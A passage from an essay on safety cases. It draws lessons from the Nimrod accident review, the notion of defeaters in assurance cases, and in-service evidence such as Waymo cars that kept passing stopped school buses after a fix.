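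A military accident strongly supports her objection. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case, drawn up between 2001 and 2005, was full of errors and had missed the dangers that mattered. The people responsible had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

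Haddon-Cave nevertheless wanted to keep safety cases. He recommended making them shorter and clearer, and calling them "risk cases" so that their writers would look for danger. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly expect the people who write an assurance case to search for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false, and to record how they dealt with each one. For the guard, "someone may wear clothes that the model has never seen" would be a defeater of the second claim, and the test of 3 million entries would not remove it.

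This is a good reply to the charge of bias, but it cannot supply missing evidence. Without that evidence, developers can at best acknowledge in the safety case that a claim is unsupported, and the assessor has to be willing to reject it. Assessors are probably more tempted to accept unsupported claims about learned components than about relays, because there is no handbook of failure rates for learned components to check the argument against.

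Evidence from systems in service can help by disproving a safety claim. For example, Waymo finished installing a fix for its school bus problem in November 2025, but some of its cars passed stopped school buses after that. If a safety case had claimed that "the update stops cars from passing school buses" and tracked the number of such incidents, they would have disproved the claim within weeks or months. The evidence would have come this early because cars pass stopped buses much more often than they hit children. Where a dangerous error is not preceded by frequent, harmless ones, the first evidence against the claim may be an accident.
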